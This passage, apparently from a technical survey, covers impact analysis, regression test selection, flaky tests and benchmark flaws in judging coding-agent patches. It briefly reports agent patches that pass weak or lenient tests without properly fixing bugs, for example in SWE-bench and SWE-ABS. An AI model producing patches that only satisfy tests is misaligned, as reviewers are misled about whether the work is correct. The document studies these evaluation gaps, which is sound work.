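The nightly report is hard to find because its only link to the edit runs through the database. Tavakoli and Alimadadi report that they used history to find such links, through databases, files, caches and outside services, that their recorder had missed. They also found functions that shared only a piece of text, such as a file path or an event name. A reviewer can look for such links by hand. For example, a reviewer who sees that the import writes to the payments table can search the code for every other mention of that table.

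| Evidence | Refund form | Nightly report | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call graph | False alarm | Missed | Functions chosen while the program runs |
| Slicing | False alarm | Missed | Data that leaves the program and comes back |
| Comparison of meaning | Ruled out, if the tool keeps callers apart | Missed | Code outside the files compared |
| Recordings | False alarm, if a test runs the form | Missed | Anything the tests did not run |
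| History | Depends on past edits | Found, if developers edited both together | New code |

Configuration complicates impact analysis in two ways. *Assessing the Exposure of Software Changes* points out that the same edit can have different effects in different versions of a product. For example, a change meant only for Windows may reach other platforms too. Its tool reads the build instructions, which determine what code goes into each version, to help developers see which versions a change reaches. The configuration itself may also change. Seedat (2026), in *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts*, treats a new configuration value or a new requirement as a change that needs its own impact analysis, and notes that existing tools tend to rely on a single kind of evidence.

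An analysis of the shop's program also cannot predict what other companies' services will do, because the shop's code base contains only the code that calls them. Suppose the import also sends each payment to an outside accounting service. The analysis can examine the code that sends the payment, but it cannot determine how the service will handle a payment of zero.

Timing can link two parts of a program that share no data. If the nightly report starts at 2 a.m. because the import has always finished by then, a change that slows the import can make the report wrong. A call graph does not show how long anything takes, and a recording of a run is a poor guide to timing because logging slows the program down.

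### How well do language models predict impact?

A language model can read comments, names and the bug report as well as the calls, so it might connect an import and a report that share only the name of a table. So far, the published scores are low. In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (2025) gave GPT-5 a link to a project's code as it stood before a commit, along with the seed changes (the edits that set off the others in the commit), and asked what else had to change. Across 40 commits from Java projects, the median F1 was 0.0%, which means the model named no correct items on at least half of the commits.

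The median stayed at zero when GPT-5 also received the seed edits themselves, although the 75th-percentile score across commits rose from 22% to 40%. The test was harsh because an answer counted only if the full name matched exactly, and because the model had to look up the code through web search. A coding agent normally has a local copy to search.

Later tools narrow the search before the model selects the affected methods. Yadavally and Nguyen's RIPPLE starts from one edited method. It collects the methods that changed in the last 100 commits that touched the same file, then adds others that those methods call or that belong to the same classes. A language model writes a plan for the fix from the bug report, then uses the plan to select the affected methods. RIPPLE repeats this selection and keeps only the methods that the model picks every time.

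katIA starts from a list of direct links, such as the callers of an edited method and the functions it calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the list along with the seed changes and the bug report, and can remove items or add new ones. One version does this with a single prompt. The other divides the work among three model calls, which gather evidence, revise the list and write out the answer.

| Method | Commits | Precision | Recall | F1 |
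|---|---|---|---|---|
| History alone | 100 | 4.9% | 17.1% | 5.2% |
| Calls and shared classes alone | 100 | 7.6% | 64.7% | 11.1% |
| RIPPLE with GPT-4o | 100 | 28.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| katIA's direct links alone | 263 | 16.9% | 24.9% | 15.6% |
| katIA, single prompt | 263 | 39.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| katIA, three model calls | 263 | 37.8% | 38.0% | 33.3% |

The first three rows come from Yadavally and Nguyen and the rest from Stengg and colleagues. Each F1 is an average of the scores for individual commits, so it can be lower than the precision and recall beside it suggest. It also isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's zero, which is a median. In the katIA rows, an answer is counted as right if the class and the item's own name match. When the full name has to match, including the types of a method's parameters, the best score falls from 33.3% to 29.1%. RIPPLE predicts only methods, and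 its 100 commits are a different sample, so katIA's lead over it is approximate.

In both studies, the language model mainly improves precision by removing items that are linked to the edit but did not need to change. This saves a reviewer's time, but it can also remove real effects. Before RIPPLE's model filters the list, it contains 76.8% of the right methods and leaves out 86.4% of the project. Afterwards, it contains only 36.3% of the right methods. The longer list may be the better starting point for deciding whether to admit a change, because missing an effect usually does more harm than checking an unaffected method. But the projects averaged about 3,100 methods, so the longer list would have roughly 400, which is more than a person can read for every patch.

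Asking a model the same question again can also produce a different list. Over three runs of the single-prompt version, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave identical answers for 262 of the 263 commits, Qwen3 Coder Plus for 110 and GPT-5.4 Mini for 57. The version with three calls typically took 11 seconds and cost less than one US cent per commit, so price is not much of an obstacle.

These scores probably understate what current agents can do. Stengg and colleagues tested none of the models in the BOBA-BENCH comparison, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models they did test had no access to the code base, and they suggest this may be why those models often got full names wrong. It is unknown how much better a stronger model with a local copy of the code would do.

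Better predictions of which behaviours a change could affect do not automatically lead to safer patches. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) gave a small open-weight model a map from source files to related tests. The share of tests it broke fell from 6.08% to 1.82%, but the share of patches that broke at least one test did not fall.

### What the scores count

Stengg and colleagues scored katIA on Constantinople, a data set they labelled by hand. It covers 263 commits from 22 Java projects and 1,931 changed entities, which are classes, methods and fields (the variables that a class stores). The labellers marked 498 entities as seeds, 1,327 as impacted and 106 as unrelated to the bug. An entity counts as impacted if the developers changed it because of a seed change rather than directly because of the bug report.

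People often disagree about which entities those are. Three people labelled the same 100 commits. For each pair of labellers, the researchers divided the number of entities that both had given a particular label by the number that at least one had. This overlap averaged 51% for the "impacted" label and 56% over all labels. An overlap of 51% corresponds to an F1 of about 68%, so a careful person scored against a colleague's labels would also fall well short of 100%. The labellers settled their differences on these commits by majority vote and discussion, but most of the data set comes from a later stage in which only one person labelled each commit.

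The researchers excluded 117 of the 400 commits they sampled because those commits did not contain both a seed and an impacted change. Every remaining commit therefore has at least one further effect to find, so the scores do not show how often katIA would raise a false alarm over a change that affects nothing else. That rate would matter to a reviewer who sees many small patches.

Constantinople's most serious limit for deciding whether to admit a patch is that it counts code as affected if developers also edited it, not if its behaviour changed. RIPPLE's answer key has the same limit. The scores are therefore a reasonable guide to whether a tool can spot an incomplete patch, one that changes a function without updating a caller that needed it, but a poor guide to whether it can spot unintended behaviour changes in code that nobody edited.

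Suppose the shop's own developers had made the broad edit to parse_amount and had also changed the import so that it still rejected rows without an amount. Under Constantinople's rules, the import would count as impacted. If they had forgotten to change the import, the commit would not include it, and a tool that correctly warned about it would lose precision. The nightly report would not count in either case, even when it prints a wrong number, because its code doesn't need to be edited.

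## Which existing tests must be run?

The easiest evidence to get about the behaviours a patch could affect comes from the project's existing tests. Projects usually run all of them by default, which is a good practice because nobody then has to argue that a skipped test didn't matter. Small projects rarely have a reason to do anything else, but the number of tests varies enormously between projects. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 330 tests in Tornado, a Python library for network programs, and about 170,000 in pandas, a library for data analysis.

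At a hundredth of a second per test, one full pandas run would take 28 minutes. A developer can wait that long for a single patch, but an agent that tests five attempts would need more than two hours. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, add that a large suite can be too long for a language model to read at once, and that irrelevant tests distract the model. The alternative is regression test selection, which means choosing which existing tests to run for a given change.

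### Safe selection

A selection of tests is safe if it includes every existing test whose outcome the change could alter. The idea goes back to work by Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold in the 1990s. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *SYNAPSE* that safe selection requires a deterministic program and a controlled test environment.

Let T be the whole test suite, X the code that the patch edits, and run(t) the code that test t executes on the base version. The selection is then

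S = { t in T : run(t) ∩ X is not empty },

or every test that executes some of the edited code. To see why this is safe, take a test outside S and start it on both versions from the same state. Its first step executes code that the patch didn't touch, so both versions arrive at the same second state. The same holds for the second step, and so on to the end. The test must therefore give the same result on both versions, and running it again would tell the reviewer nothing.

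The argument fails if the program is not deterministic. Suppose a checkout test picks its form entries at random and skipped the discount box when the tool recorded it. The record would show no link between the test and parse_amount, but the test may well call parse_amount on its next run.

It also fails if anything outside the code differs between the two runs, such as the database, the clock or a library version. Suppose the nightly-report test counts the rows in the payments table, and the bank-import test leaves rows behind in that table. The report test never executes parse_amount, but if an edit to parse_amount changes what the import test leaves behind, the report test's result can change too. Giving every test a fresh database prevents this.

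A patch can add a function that takes over calls from an older one. Records made on the base version can't include the new function, so the tool must treat the place where the program chooses between the two functions as edited.

A safe selection includes every test whose result the edit could change, but it gives little information about which behaviours are affected. If the report's test fills a fresh table with three ordinary payments, a safe selection rightly skips it, even though the agent's edit makes the real report count payments that never took place. Skipping a test therefore doesn't show that the behaviour it is named after is unaffected.

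### Tracking functions, classes or files

Tools differ in the size of the unit they track. Suppose parse_amount shares a file with format_amount, which prints sums of money on receipts.

| Existing test | Code it runs in that file | Tracking by function | Tracking by file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout, discount of 5.00 | parse_amount | Run | Run |
| Bank file, row with 120.00 | parse_amount | Run | Run |
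| Printed receipt | format_amount | Skip | Run |
| Customer login | None | Skip | Skip |

Both selections are safe for the edit to parse_amount. Tracking by function skips one more test, but tracking by file needs a simpler record, which leaves less room for error. Tracking by class falls in between, and would include the receipt test only if the two functions belonged to the same class.

Alonso and colleagues cite earlier tools at all three levels. Chianti tracks methods, the tools evaluated by Legunsen and colleagues track classes by analysing the source code, and Ekstazi, by Gligoric and colleagues, records which files each test uses as it runs. Recording files can in principle also reveal that a test depends on a settings file, which a map of function calls would omit. Selecting tests only by analysing the code has the same gaps as the call graph, such as functions looked up by name,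 so it may skip a test that should run and is then no longer safe.

The Python add-on pytest-testmon records which code each test executes and, after an edit, reruns only the tests that executed the changed code. Deng and colleagues built it into PerfAgent, a system that uses a coding agent to speed up existing code without changing its results. The agent may submit up to five times per task, and after each submission PerfAgent runs the selected tests and reports any failures to the agent. They tested it on two benchmarks of about a hundred tasks each, GSO and SWE-fficiency-Lite. They first ran each test suite five times in random order and removed every test that failed even once, which removed much of the non-determinism.

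Selection reduced the number of tests by 66% to 99% on GSO and by 47% to 98% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. The ranges are wide partly because the average reduction differs between projects.

| Project | Benchmark | Tests available | Tests selected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray | SWE-fficiency-Lite | 13,786 | 7,346 | 47% |
| pandas | SWE-fficiency-Lite | 164,893 | 31,666 | 81% |
| pandas | GSO | 130,002 | 4,691 | 96% |
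| NumPy | SWE-fficiency-Lite | 28,860 | 3,164 | 89% |
| NumPy | GSO | 34,458 | 109 | 99.7% |
| llama-cpp | GSO | 6 | 0 | 100% |

Some of this reduction probably comes from missing relevant tests, because testmon tracks only Python and many of these projects do their heavy computation in C, C++ or Rust. Human experts edited code in such languages in 59% of the GSO tasks but in only 12% of the SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks, and the selections for pandas and NumPy are far smaller on GSO. For llama-cpp, testmon selected no tests at all. Deng and colleagues say the selection misses no regressions, but they concede later in the paper that it can miss a fault in compiled code.

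The saving on a particular patch is also hard to predict. For pandas on SWE-fficiency-Lite, the standard deviation of the number of tests selected was about 48,000, which is 1.5 times the average. The number may range from a handful for an edit to a rarely used function to most of the suite for an edit to a central one.

Sending the failures back to the agent helped it produce correct patches. With only timing results, it produced them on 80% of SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks and 91% of GSO tasks. With the selected tests, it reached 93% and 96%. Each figure comes from a single run with GPT-5.1, and SWE-fficiency-Lite grades correctness with tests from the project's own suite, so the agent had probably seen some of the grading tests. The experiment also doesn't compare the selected tests with the full suite, so it doesn't show how much the selection missed.

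A trained predictor trades safety for speed. It learns from past changes and their test results how likely each test is to fail after a given edit, and runs only those most likely to fail. Since most tests that execute edited code still pass, it can skip many that a safe selection would have to include. But if it skips 5,000 tests that each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, it will miss an average of one failing test for every two changes. A team can accept this if it also runs the full suite every night, but the risk is harder to justify when the selection is the last check before merging.

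### Tests that a language model chooses

Many coding agents use neither method and choose which tests to run themselves. In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) examined the recorded actions of five agent systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real requests to Python projects. They counted a test file as relevant if it contained any of the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests for that task, and checked whether the agent had run at least one relevant file.

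Of the three systems that follow a fixed sequence of steps, AutoCodeRover ran relevant tests in 100% of cases, Agentless in 45% and MASAI in 4%. AutoCodeRover runs the whole suite by default, so its score doesn't reflect any skill at choosing tests. Agentless runs the tests at the start and uses a language model to filter them before any patch exists. MASAI has no separate step for regression tests. It ran some existing tests on more than 85% of tasks, but they were nearly always the wrong ones, so an accurate report that an agent ran tests can be almost worthless as evidence.

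These systems ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, and current models may choose tests better. The agents in BOBA-BENCH nearly always ran tests before submitting, but this doesn't show which tests they picked. Ceka and colleagues also found that agents completed more tasks when they had run relevant tests. This doesn't prove that the tests helped, because an agent that has located the right part of the program is more likely both to fix it and to find its tests.

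TestPrune, the tool that Chen and colleagues built, gives a language model a smaller part in the choice. It starts from the text of the request, before anyone has written a patch:

1. A model reads the request and names the functions most likely to need changing.
2. The model picks test files that seem to exercise those functions.
3. TestPrune runs the tests in those files and records which lines of the suspicious functions each one executes.
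4. It keeps the test that covers the most lines, then the test that covers the most of the remaining lines, and continues until no test adds anything. If more than three tests tie, the model chooses among them.

The test set that TestPrune selects is, on average, less than a thousandth the size of the full suite. Chen and colleagues report a precision of 0.63, and the selected tests covered 71% of the faulty lines that the full suite covered. With these tests, the agent systems SWE-agent and Trae completed 8.0% to 9.4% more tasks, and Agentless completed 9.4% to 12.9% more. These are relative gains, so a system that had completed 30 tasks out of 100 would complete about 33. Running TestPrune cost two to five US cents per task.

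TestPrune is useful to an agent that is still looking for a fix, but it is a poor basis for admitting one. To keep the test set small, it drops tests whose lines are already covered by other tests, but two tests can execute the same lines with different inputs. If one test's bank file contains "120.00" and another's contains "1,200.00", both tests may run every line of the normal path through parse_amount, and a patch that mishandles the comma would break only the second.

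Selecting tests based on the request is a deeper problem. A model that reads "Treat a blank discount box as zero" is likely to pick checkout tests. The request doesn't mention the bank-file import, which is why nobody thought about it. The patch already exists by the time a reviewer must decide, so selection can start from the edited code instead.

### Does it help to tell the agent which tests are at risk?

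TDAD, Alonso and colleagues' tool for giving an agent a map of related tests, reads a Python project without running it and builds a graph of files, functions, classes and tests. The links record which file contains each function, which functions call which, which files import which, which classes inherit from which, and which tests exercise which code.

TDAD infers the last kind of link mainly from names. It assumes that a file called test_amounts.py tests amounts.py, and falls back on partial matches and neighbouring folders when the names differ. Once it knows which files have changed, it searches for tests in four ways and scores each result:

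score = 0.7 × strategy weight + 0.3 × confidence.

| How the test relates to the edited code | Weight | Confidence | Score | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 | High |
| Depends on the same file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 | Medium |
| Reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 | Medium |
| Imports the file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 | Low |

A test that qualifies in several ways keeps its highest score, and TDAD lists at most 50 tests unless the user changes the limit. The scores rank tests but are not probabilities of failure. Alonso and colleagues set the constants by judgement and then refined them with automated tuning.

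For the edit to parse_amount, a test of the function itself would score 0.965. A test that loads a bank file reaches the function through the import and would score 0.658 if no closer link applies. Tests close to the edit rank higher, but an accidental regression often appears further away, in a caller nobody had considered. If more than 50 tests checked parse_amount directly, the bank-file test would drop off the list.

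Instead of the graph, the agent receives a text file that lists the test files for each source file. It also receives 20 lines of instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

In the main experiment, the model Qwen3-Coder 30B attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in three ways. The first used the ordinary instructions. The second added test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test before the code, but didn't name any existing tests at risk. The third combined test-driven development with TDAD's test list.

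| Result | Ordinary instructions | Test-first instructions | With TDAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches that changed anything | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Pass-to-pass tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Tests broken | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30.2%) | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.8%) |
| Patches that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

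(Alonso and colleagues print 33.3% for TDAD's share of patches, but their own count of 25 out of 74 gives 33.8%.)

Alonso and colleagues report a 70% reduction in regressions, measured by the number of broken tests. They prefer to count tests because a patch that breaks 322 tests is worse than one that breaks a single test. This is a reasonable measure of damage, but it means that a few patches that break many tests can determine the result. A reviewer judges individual patches, and a patch from the TDAD runs was no less likely to contain a regression.

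TDAD's runs broke 407 fewer tests than the ordinary runs, but three tasks account for 394 of that difference. On one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the ordinary patch broke all 322 tests and the TDAD patch broke 12, a difference of 310. Another 84 come from two tasks on which the TDAD run returned an empty patch, which could not break anything. The other tasks together account for the remaining 13.

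The evidence that test-first instructions cause harm also comes from very few tasks. On three tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, the test-first patches broke all 603 tests, while the ordinary runs broke four tests on one task and returned empty patches on the other two. On the Astropy task where TDAD looked so effective, the test-first patch broke even fewer tests, only 4 of the 322. Without the five tasks that Alonso and colleagues list as having severe damage, the share of broken tests is 1.84% with ordinary instructions, 1.59% with test-first instructions and 1.74% with TDAD. Removing the worst cases after seeing the results is not a valid way to estimate an average, but it shows that the three methods barely differed on the other tasks.

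The number of empty patches rose from 14 to 26. Alonso and colleagues suggest that the agent held back when the test list indicated that a change was risky. But the added instructions may have been the cause, since the test-first runs produced 25 empty patches without a test list.

The model was also small and heavily compressed. It ran on consumer hardware, could process only about 32,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) at a time and had 15 minutes per task. According to Alonso and colleagues, the same model resolves about 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with fuller supporting software, against 31% in this study. They argue that the long test-first instructions left too little room for the code the model needed, and they acknowledge that larger models might not be affected in the same way. They ran no significance tests.

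In a second experiment, another small model attempted 25 tasks. It resolved eight with TDAD and six without, but no patch broke a test in either case, so the experiment can't confirm the main claim.

Alonso and colleagues' report that no patch both resolved its task and broke an existing test is also questionable. If that were generally true, a reviewer could catch every regression by testing only the requested change, and the BOBA-BENCH results show otherwise. The finding may result from how the patches were graded. Standard SWE-bench grading, as Ceka and colleagues describe it, counts a task as resolved only if the pass-to-pass tests also pass, so a patch that broke one of those tests could not count as resolving its task. Alonso and colleagues define resolution by the fail-to-pass tests alone, but they used the standard grading software, which may have applied the stricter definition.

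Giving an agent a list of related tests takes almost no effort and may occasionally prevent a disastrous change. But the evidence doesn't support running fewer checks before admitting a patch just because the agent had such a list.

### When the edited file contains instructions for an agent

Some patches change skills rather than code. Skills are documents in ordinary language that tell an agent how to carry out a kind of task, and projects increasingly include them. The step-by-step argument for safe selection doesn't hold for skills. It relies on an ordinary program executing one instruction at a time, which lets a tool record the instructions a test reached. A language model reads the whole document, so any sentence in it might influence any answer.

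Li and colleagues ran into this difficulty when building Synapse, a system that repairs skills automatically. Synapse can't observe which instructions the model used, so it asks the model to report them, and the answers vary from one request to the next. In place of the guarantee, they state an assumption they call one-hop locality: if a test used neither the edited instruction nor one directly linked to it, the edit doesn't change the test's chance of passing. Two instructions are linked if one follows the other, sets a condition for it, or supplies information it uses. Under this assumption, it is enough to run the tests that used the edited instruction or one directly linked to it.

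One of their repairs was to a skill for answering questions about scanned documents. The skill included an instruction to leave out units, so the agent gave a company's turnover as "41,809.82" without the word "crores" (tens of millions). The patch changed the instruction so that the agent would keep units printed as part of the value. On a different test, where the answer was an amount written out in words on a receipt, the agent had reported using a neighbouring instruction but not the edited one. Its answer was correct before the patch, but afterwards it contained a stray comma and failed.

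Selecting only the tests for the edited instruction would have missed that failure. Including neighbouring instructions added tests for 23 of the 37 patches in two recorded runs. But one changed answer is weak evidence that the edit caused the change when the same question can produce different answers anyway, and an edit's influence may extend beyond the next instruction. Li and colleagues state that the selection is safe only if their assumption holds. For a change to a skill, the cautious course is to run every available test several times on both versions.

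Synapse accepted the patch despite the failure on the receipt, because the patched skill passed more tests in a separate validation set. That rule suits a system meant to raise an average score. Under the preservation requirement, that failure would count as a regression unless someone decided that the new answer was acceptable.

### The blank row again

For the agent's edit to parse_amount, a safe selection contains every test that executes the function, including the checkout test with a discount of 5.00 and the bank-file test with a payment of 120.00. A reviewer can skip the login and receipt tests because the edit can't alter their results.

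All the selected tests pass, but the fault in the import remains. A selection can only include existing tests, and none of the shop's tests loads a blank row, so the whole suite would miss the fault too.

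## What does a passing regression run show?

The shop's tests all pass with the agent's edit to parse_amount, even though the edit breaks the bank-file import. To judge how much a pass shows, a reviewer needs to know how the same tests behave without the patch and how closely they check what the program does.

### Running the tests on both versions

The standard protocol is to run a fixed set of tests on the base version, apply the patch, and run the same tests again in an identical environment. Each test then has one of four results.

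| Base version | With the patch | Usual meaning | A test that would give this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The checked behaviour is unchanged | A bank file with a payment of 120.00 |
| Pass | Fail | A regression, unless the request called for the change | A blank discount box, expecting an error |
| Fail | Pass | The patch made something work | A blank discount box, expecting a discount of zero |
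| Fail | Fail | The failure was there before the patch | A receipt, expecting last year's tax rate |

Without the base run, a reviewer cannot tell a failure the patch caused from one that was already there. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch* (2026) distinguishes failures unrelated to the patch from flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. A missing library, for example, can make a test fail every time, with or without the patch.

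A test that passes before the patch and fails after it shows a regression only if the behaviour it checks lies outside D, the set of situations that the request was meant to change. The narrower edit to the checkout is sound, but it would also fail a test that expects an error for a blank discount box. If a test fails both before and after the patch, the patch may still have caused damage that the test didn't reveal. Even a change from failing to passing can indicate a problem. In BOBA-BENCH, Claude Fable 5 made two outdated tests pass by restoring a colon that an earlier request had removed.

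Software that reads test results can also misread them. SWE-bench extracts results from the text that tests print, and Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that it mishandled results spread over two lines. For one Django task, it had recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. With a corrected parser, they found errors in the expected results for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 79 faulty patches that the benchmark had counted as passing. A reviewer should therefore compare the lists of tests that ran before and after the change, since a test missing from the second list has not passed.

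### Keeping the environment the same

Comparing the patched version with an old record of the base version's results saves time, but the base version may not give the same results when rerun. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, using archived evaluations from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and uses test results to choose between its versions. They reran 1,929 evaluations six times each, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one.

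Only two evaluations gave different verdicts from run to run, but another 23 (1.2%) disagreed with the archived verdict in all six runs. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, which the isolated environment could not reach. Seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. The remaining seven had no known cause and did not recur on a second machine. Rebuilding the software environment changed 16 verdicts (0.8%). Agents in BOBA-BENCH caused a regression on only 2.5% of requests, so an error of around 1% matters, and the base version needs a fresh run alongside the patched one.

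Each version should run with the libraries it declares, but the two environments should otherwise be identical. In a separate experiment on Go tasks, Ding and colleagues supplied only the libraries that the developers' own fixes required. Of 15 patches that the benchmark had accepted, six failed because they used other library versions, and all six passed once the environment contained those versions. The researchers had chosen tasks likely to show this problem, so six in 15 is not a general failure rate.

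### Failures that come and go

Flaky tests produce false alarms even in identical environments. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a printing test for the web browser Chromium that timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 seconds when the system ran it again. The developers blamed a huge memory allocation that sometimes crashed a process.

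Rare failures add up in a large suite. Suppose that each of 2,000 tests fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, independently of the others. The probability of at least one spurious failure in a full run is

1 − 0.9999^2000 ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

The before-and-after protocol requires two full runs, which raises the probability of at least one spurious failure to 33%. If that failure occurs on the base version, the patch appears to have fixed something.

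Real rates can be much higher. Haben and colleagues examined 10,000 consecutive Chromium test runs, each on a version that another machine had already compiled. Every run had at least one flaky test, and the average was 178 out of about 200,000, or roughly one in 1,100, although the failures are spread very unevenly. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch* cites an earlier study of the testing service Travis, in which 18% of test-suite runs failed and 13% of those failures were flaky.

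The usual remedy is to rerun a failed test. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests* (2026) reports that the software company SAP uses 500 hours of computing time a day on these reruns for the main branch of a single product. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites research which found that developers spent at least 2.5% of their productive time on flaky tests, and that the reruns cost little compared with that time.

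Chromium's system reruns a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and does not block the build for it. This rule removes nearly all the false alarms in the example above, because a test that fails once in 10,000 runs will almost never fail six times in a row. A test that the patch has broken outright fails every time and blocks the build.

However, the same rule can hide an intermittent fault. Suppose an agent's patch stores the latest discount in a variable that all checkouts share, so two customers who pay at the same moment sometimes get each other's discounts. A test of simultaneous checkouts fails in 30% of runs. It blocks the build only if it fails six times in a row, which has a probability of 0.3^6, or 0.07%. Even a test that fails 90% of the time would block only 53% of builds.

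Running the suspect test equally often on both versions is safer. If it never fails in 20 runs on the base version but fails in six of 20 with the patch, the patch is the likely cause. If the patch made no difference, all six failures would fall on the patched side only about 1% of the time. Repeating the test on the trusted version can also show that a patch is not to blame. In another experiment by Ding and colleagues, two patches that a benchmark had accepted crashed intermittently, and the same crash occurred in one run of the developers' fix.

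Twenty runs are still too few to find a rare fault. If a fault appears with probability p in any one run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) calculates that 1,000 runs would expose a one-in-1,000 failure 63% of the time, but a one-in-10,000 failure less than 10% of the time. It recommends a few reruns for each change, more every night, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness.

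Tests that have been flaky before also find real faults. In the Chromium data, 2,415 builds had at least one test that failed all its reruns. In 73% of those builds, every such test had been flaky in some other build, so a team that ignored those tests would have received no warning. Haben and colleagues assume that a test that fails every rerun has found a fault, but some of these failures may come from a lasting problem with the test machines.

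Predicting which tests are flaky has the same weakness. Haben and colleagues trained a model on the words in each test's code. The model was correct for 99.2% of the failures it classified as flaky, but it also gave that label to 76% of the failures that persisted through every rerun. Its precision was high mainly because flaky failures outnumbered persistent ones by more than 90 to one.

### When the test is wrong

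A test can fail every time even when the patch is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and serious flaws were found in the tests or the task description for 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One test file imported a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the request, so a correct patch that used another name failed before the tests checked anything. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the request did not mention. One task described a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three problems.

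The audit covered difficult tasks, where flaws are more likely, so 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks still make up about 16% of all 500, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's broader definition also includes tasks whose tests are too lenient.

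These flaws mainly affect tests of the requested behaviour, which developers often write to fit their own fix. Regression tests are less prone to them because a test that passes on the base version can't require a function that only the developers' fix introduces. Such a test can still reject a good patch if it checks an incidental detail, such as the exact wording of parse_amount's error message.

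### What a pass leaves unprotected

A regression test can also be too lenient. In the simplest case, the tests never run some of the code. No test in the shop uses blank text, so the line of parse_amount that raises the error never runs. A report on coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, would mark that line as unexecuted.

A test can execute the line and still miss the fault. Suppose a developer adds a test that loads a bank file with a blank row and checks only that the import finishes. The error line now runs, and coverage of parse_amount may reach 100%. But the test passes on both versions, because the import finishes whether it rejects the row or records a payment of zero. To detect the fault, the test would have to check the payments table.

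*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in a Django task. The patch had to convert any non-text database password to text before passing it to another program. The benchmark's test used a password that was already text, so patches from 25 agents passed without the conversion.

Tests often replace a database or an outside service with a simple stand-in, which is faster and more predictable but can also give false reassurance. If the stand-in for the shop's accounting service accepts every payment, a test will pass with a payment of zero that the real service might reject. If a test of the import replaced parse_amount with a function that always returns 120, it would pass whatever the agent did to parse_amount.

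Mutation testing measures this kind of weakness. A tool plants a small fault in the code, creating a "mutant", and runs the tests. The suite detects the fault if at least one test fails; otherwise the mutant survives, which shows a gap in the suite. Traditional tools make mechanical edits, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus.

Here are three mutants of the base version of parse_amount, checked with the two existing tests that run it.

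| Planted fault | Discount of 5.00 | Payment of 120.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to every result | Fails | Fails |
| Drop everything after the decimal point | Passes | Passes |
| Return 0 for blank text instead of raising an error | Passes | Passes |

The second mutant survives because both tests happen to use whole amounts. The third mutant is the same change as the agent's edit, and no test fails on it either, so the suite never tested the import's reliance on the error. The passing run after the agent's patch therefore does not show whether that behaviour was preserved. A reviewer could have found this gap from the base version alone.

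Running the whole suite for every mutant takes a lot of computing time, so it makes sense to plant faults mainly in the code the patch edits and run only the tests that execute that code. Some mutants that survive the tests are harmless. For example, adding zero to the result of parse_amount changes the code but not what it does, so no test should fail. Such mutants have to be separated from those that reveal gaps in the tests, and SWE-ABS does this by a majority vote of three language models.

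Mutation testing would expose the missing blank row, the weak check on the import and the test that replaces parse_amount. It would miss the unrealistic stand-in for the accounting service, because changing the shop's code cannot reveal how the real service behaves.

### Patches that pass but behave differently

The problem is older than language models. SWE-ABS cites two 2015 papers, by Qi and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, on repair programs whose patches "overfit", meaning they pass a weak test suite without properly fixing the bug.

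*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined 877 patches, written by three coding agents, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed in their own pull request. When the researchers ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the developers' fix passed. The researchers had run those tests 20 times on the developers' fix to remove flaky ones, and they did not count failures that concerned only coding conventions. The projects' existing tests could catch these regressions, which is a strong argument for running the full suite where time allows.

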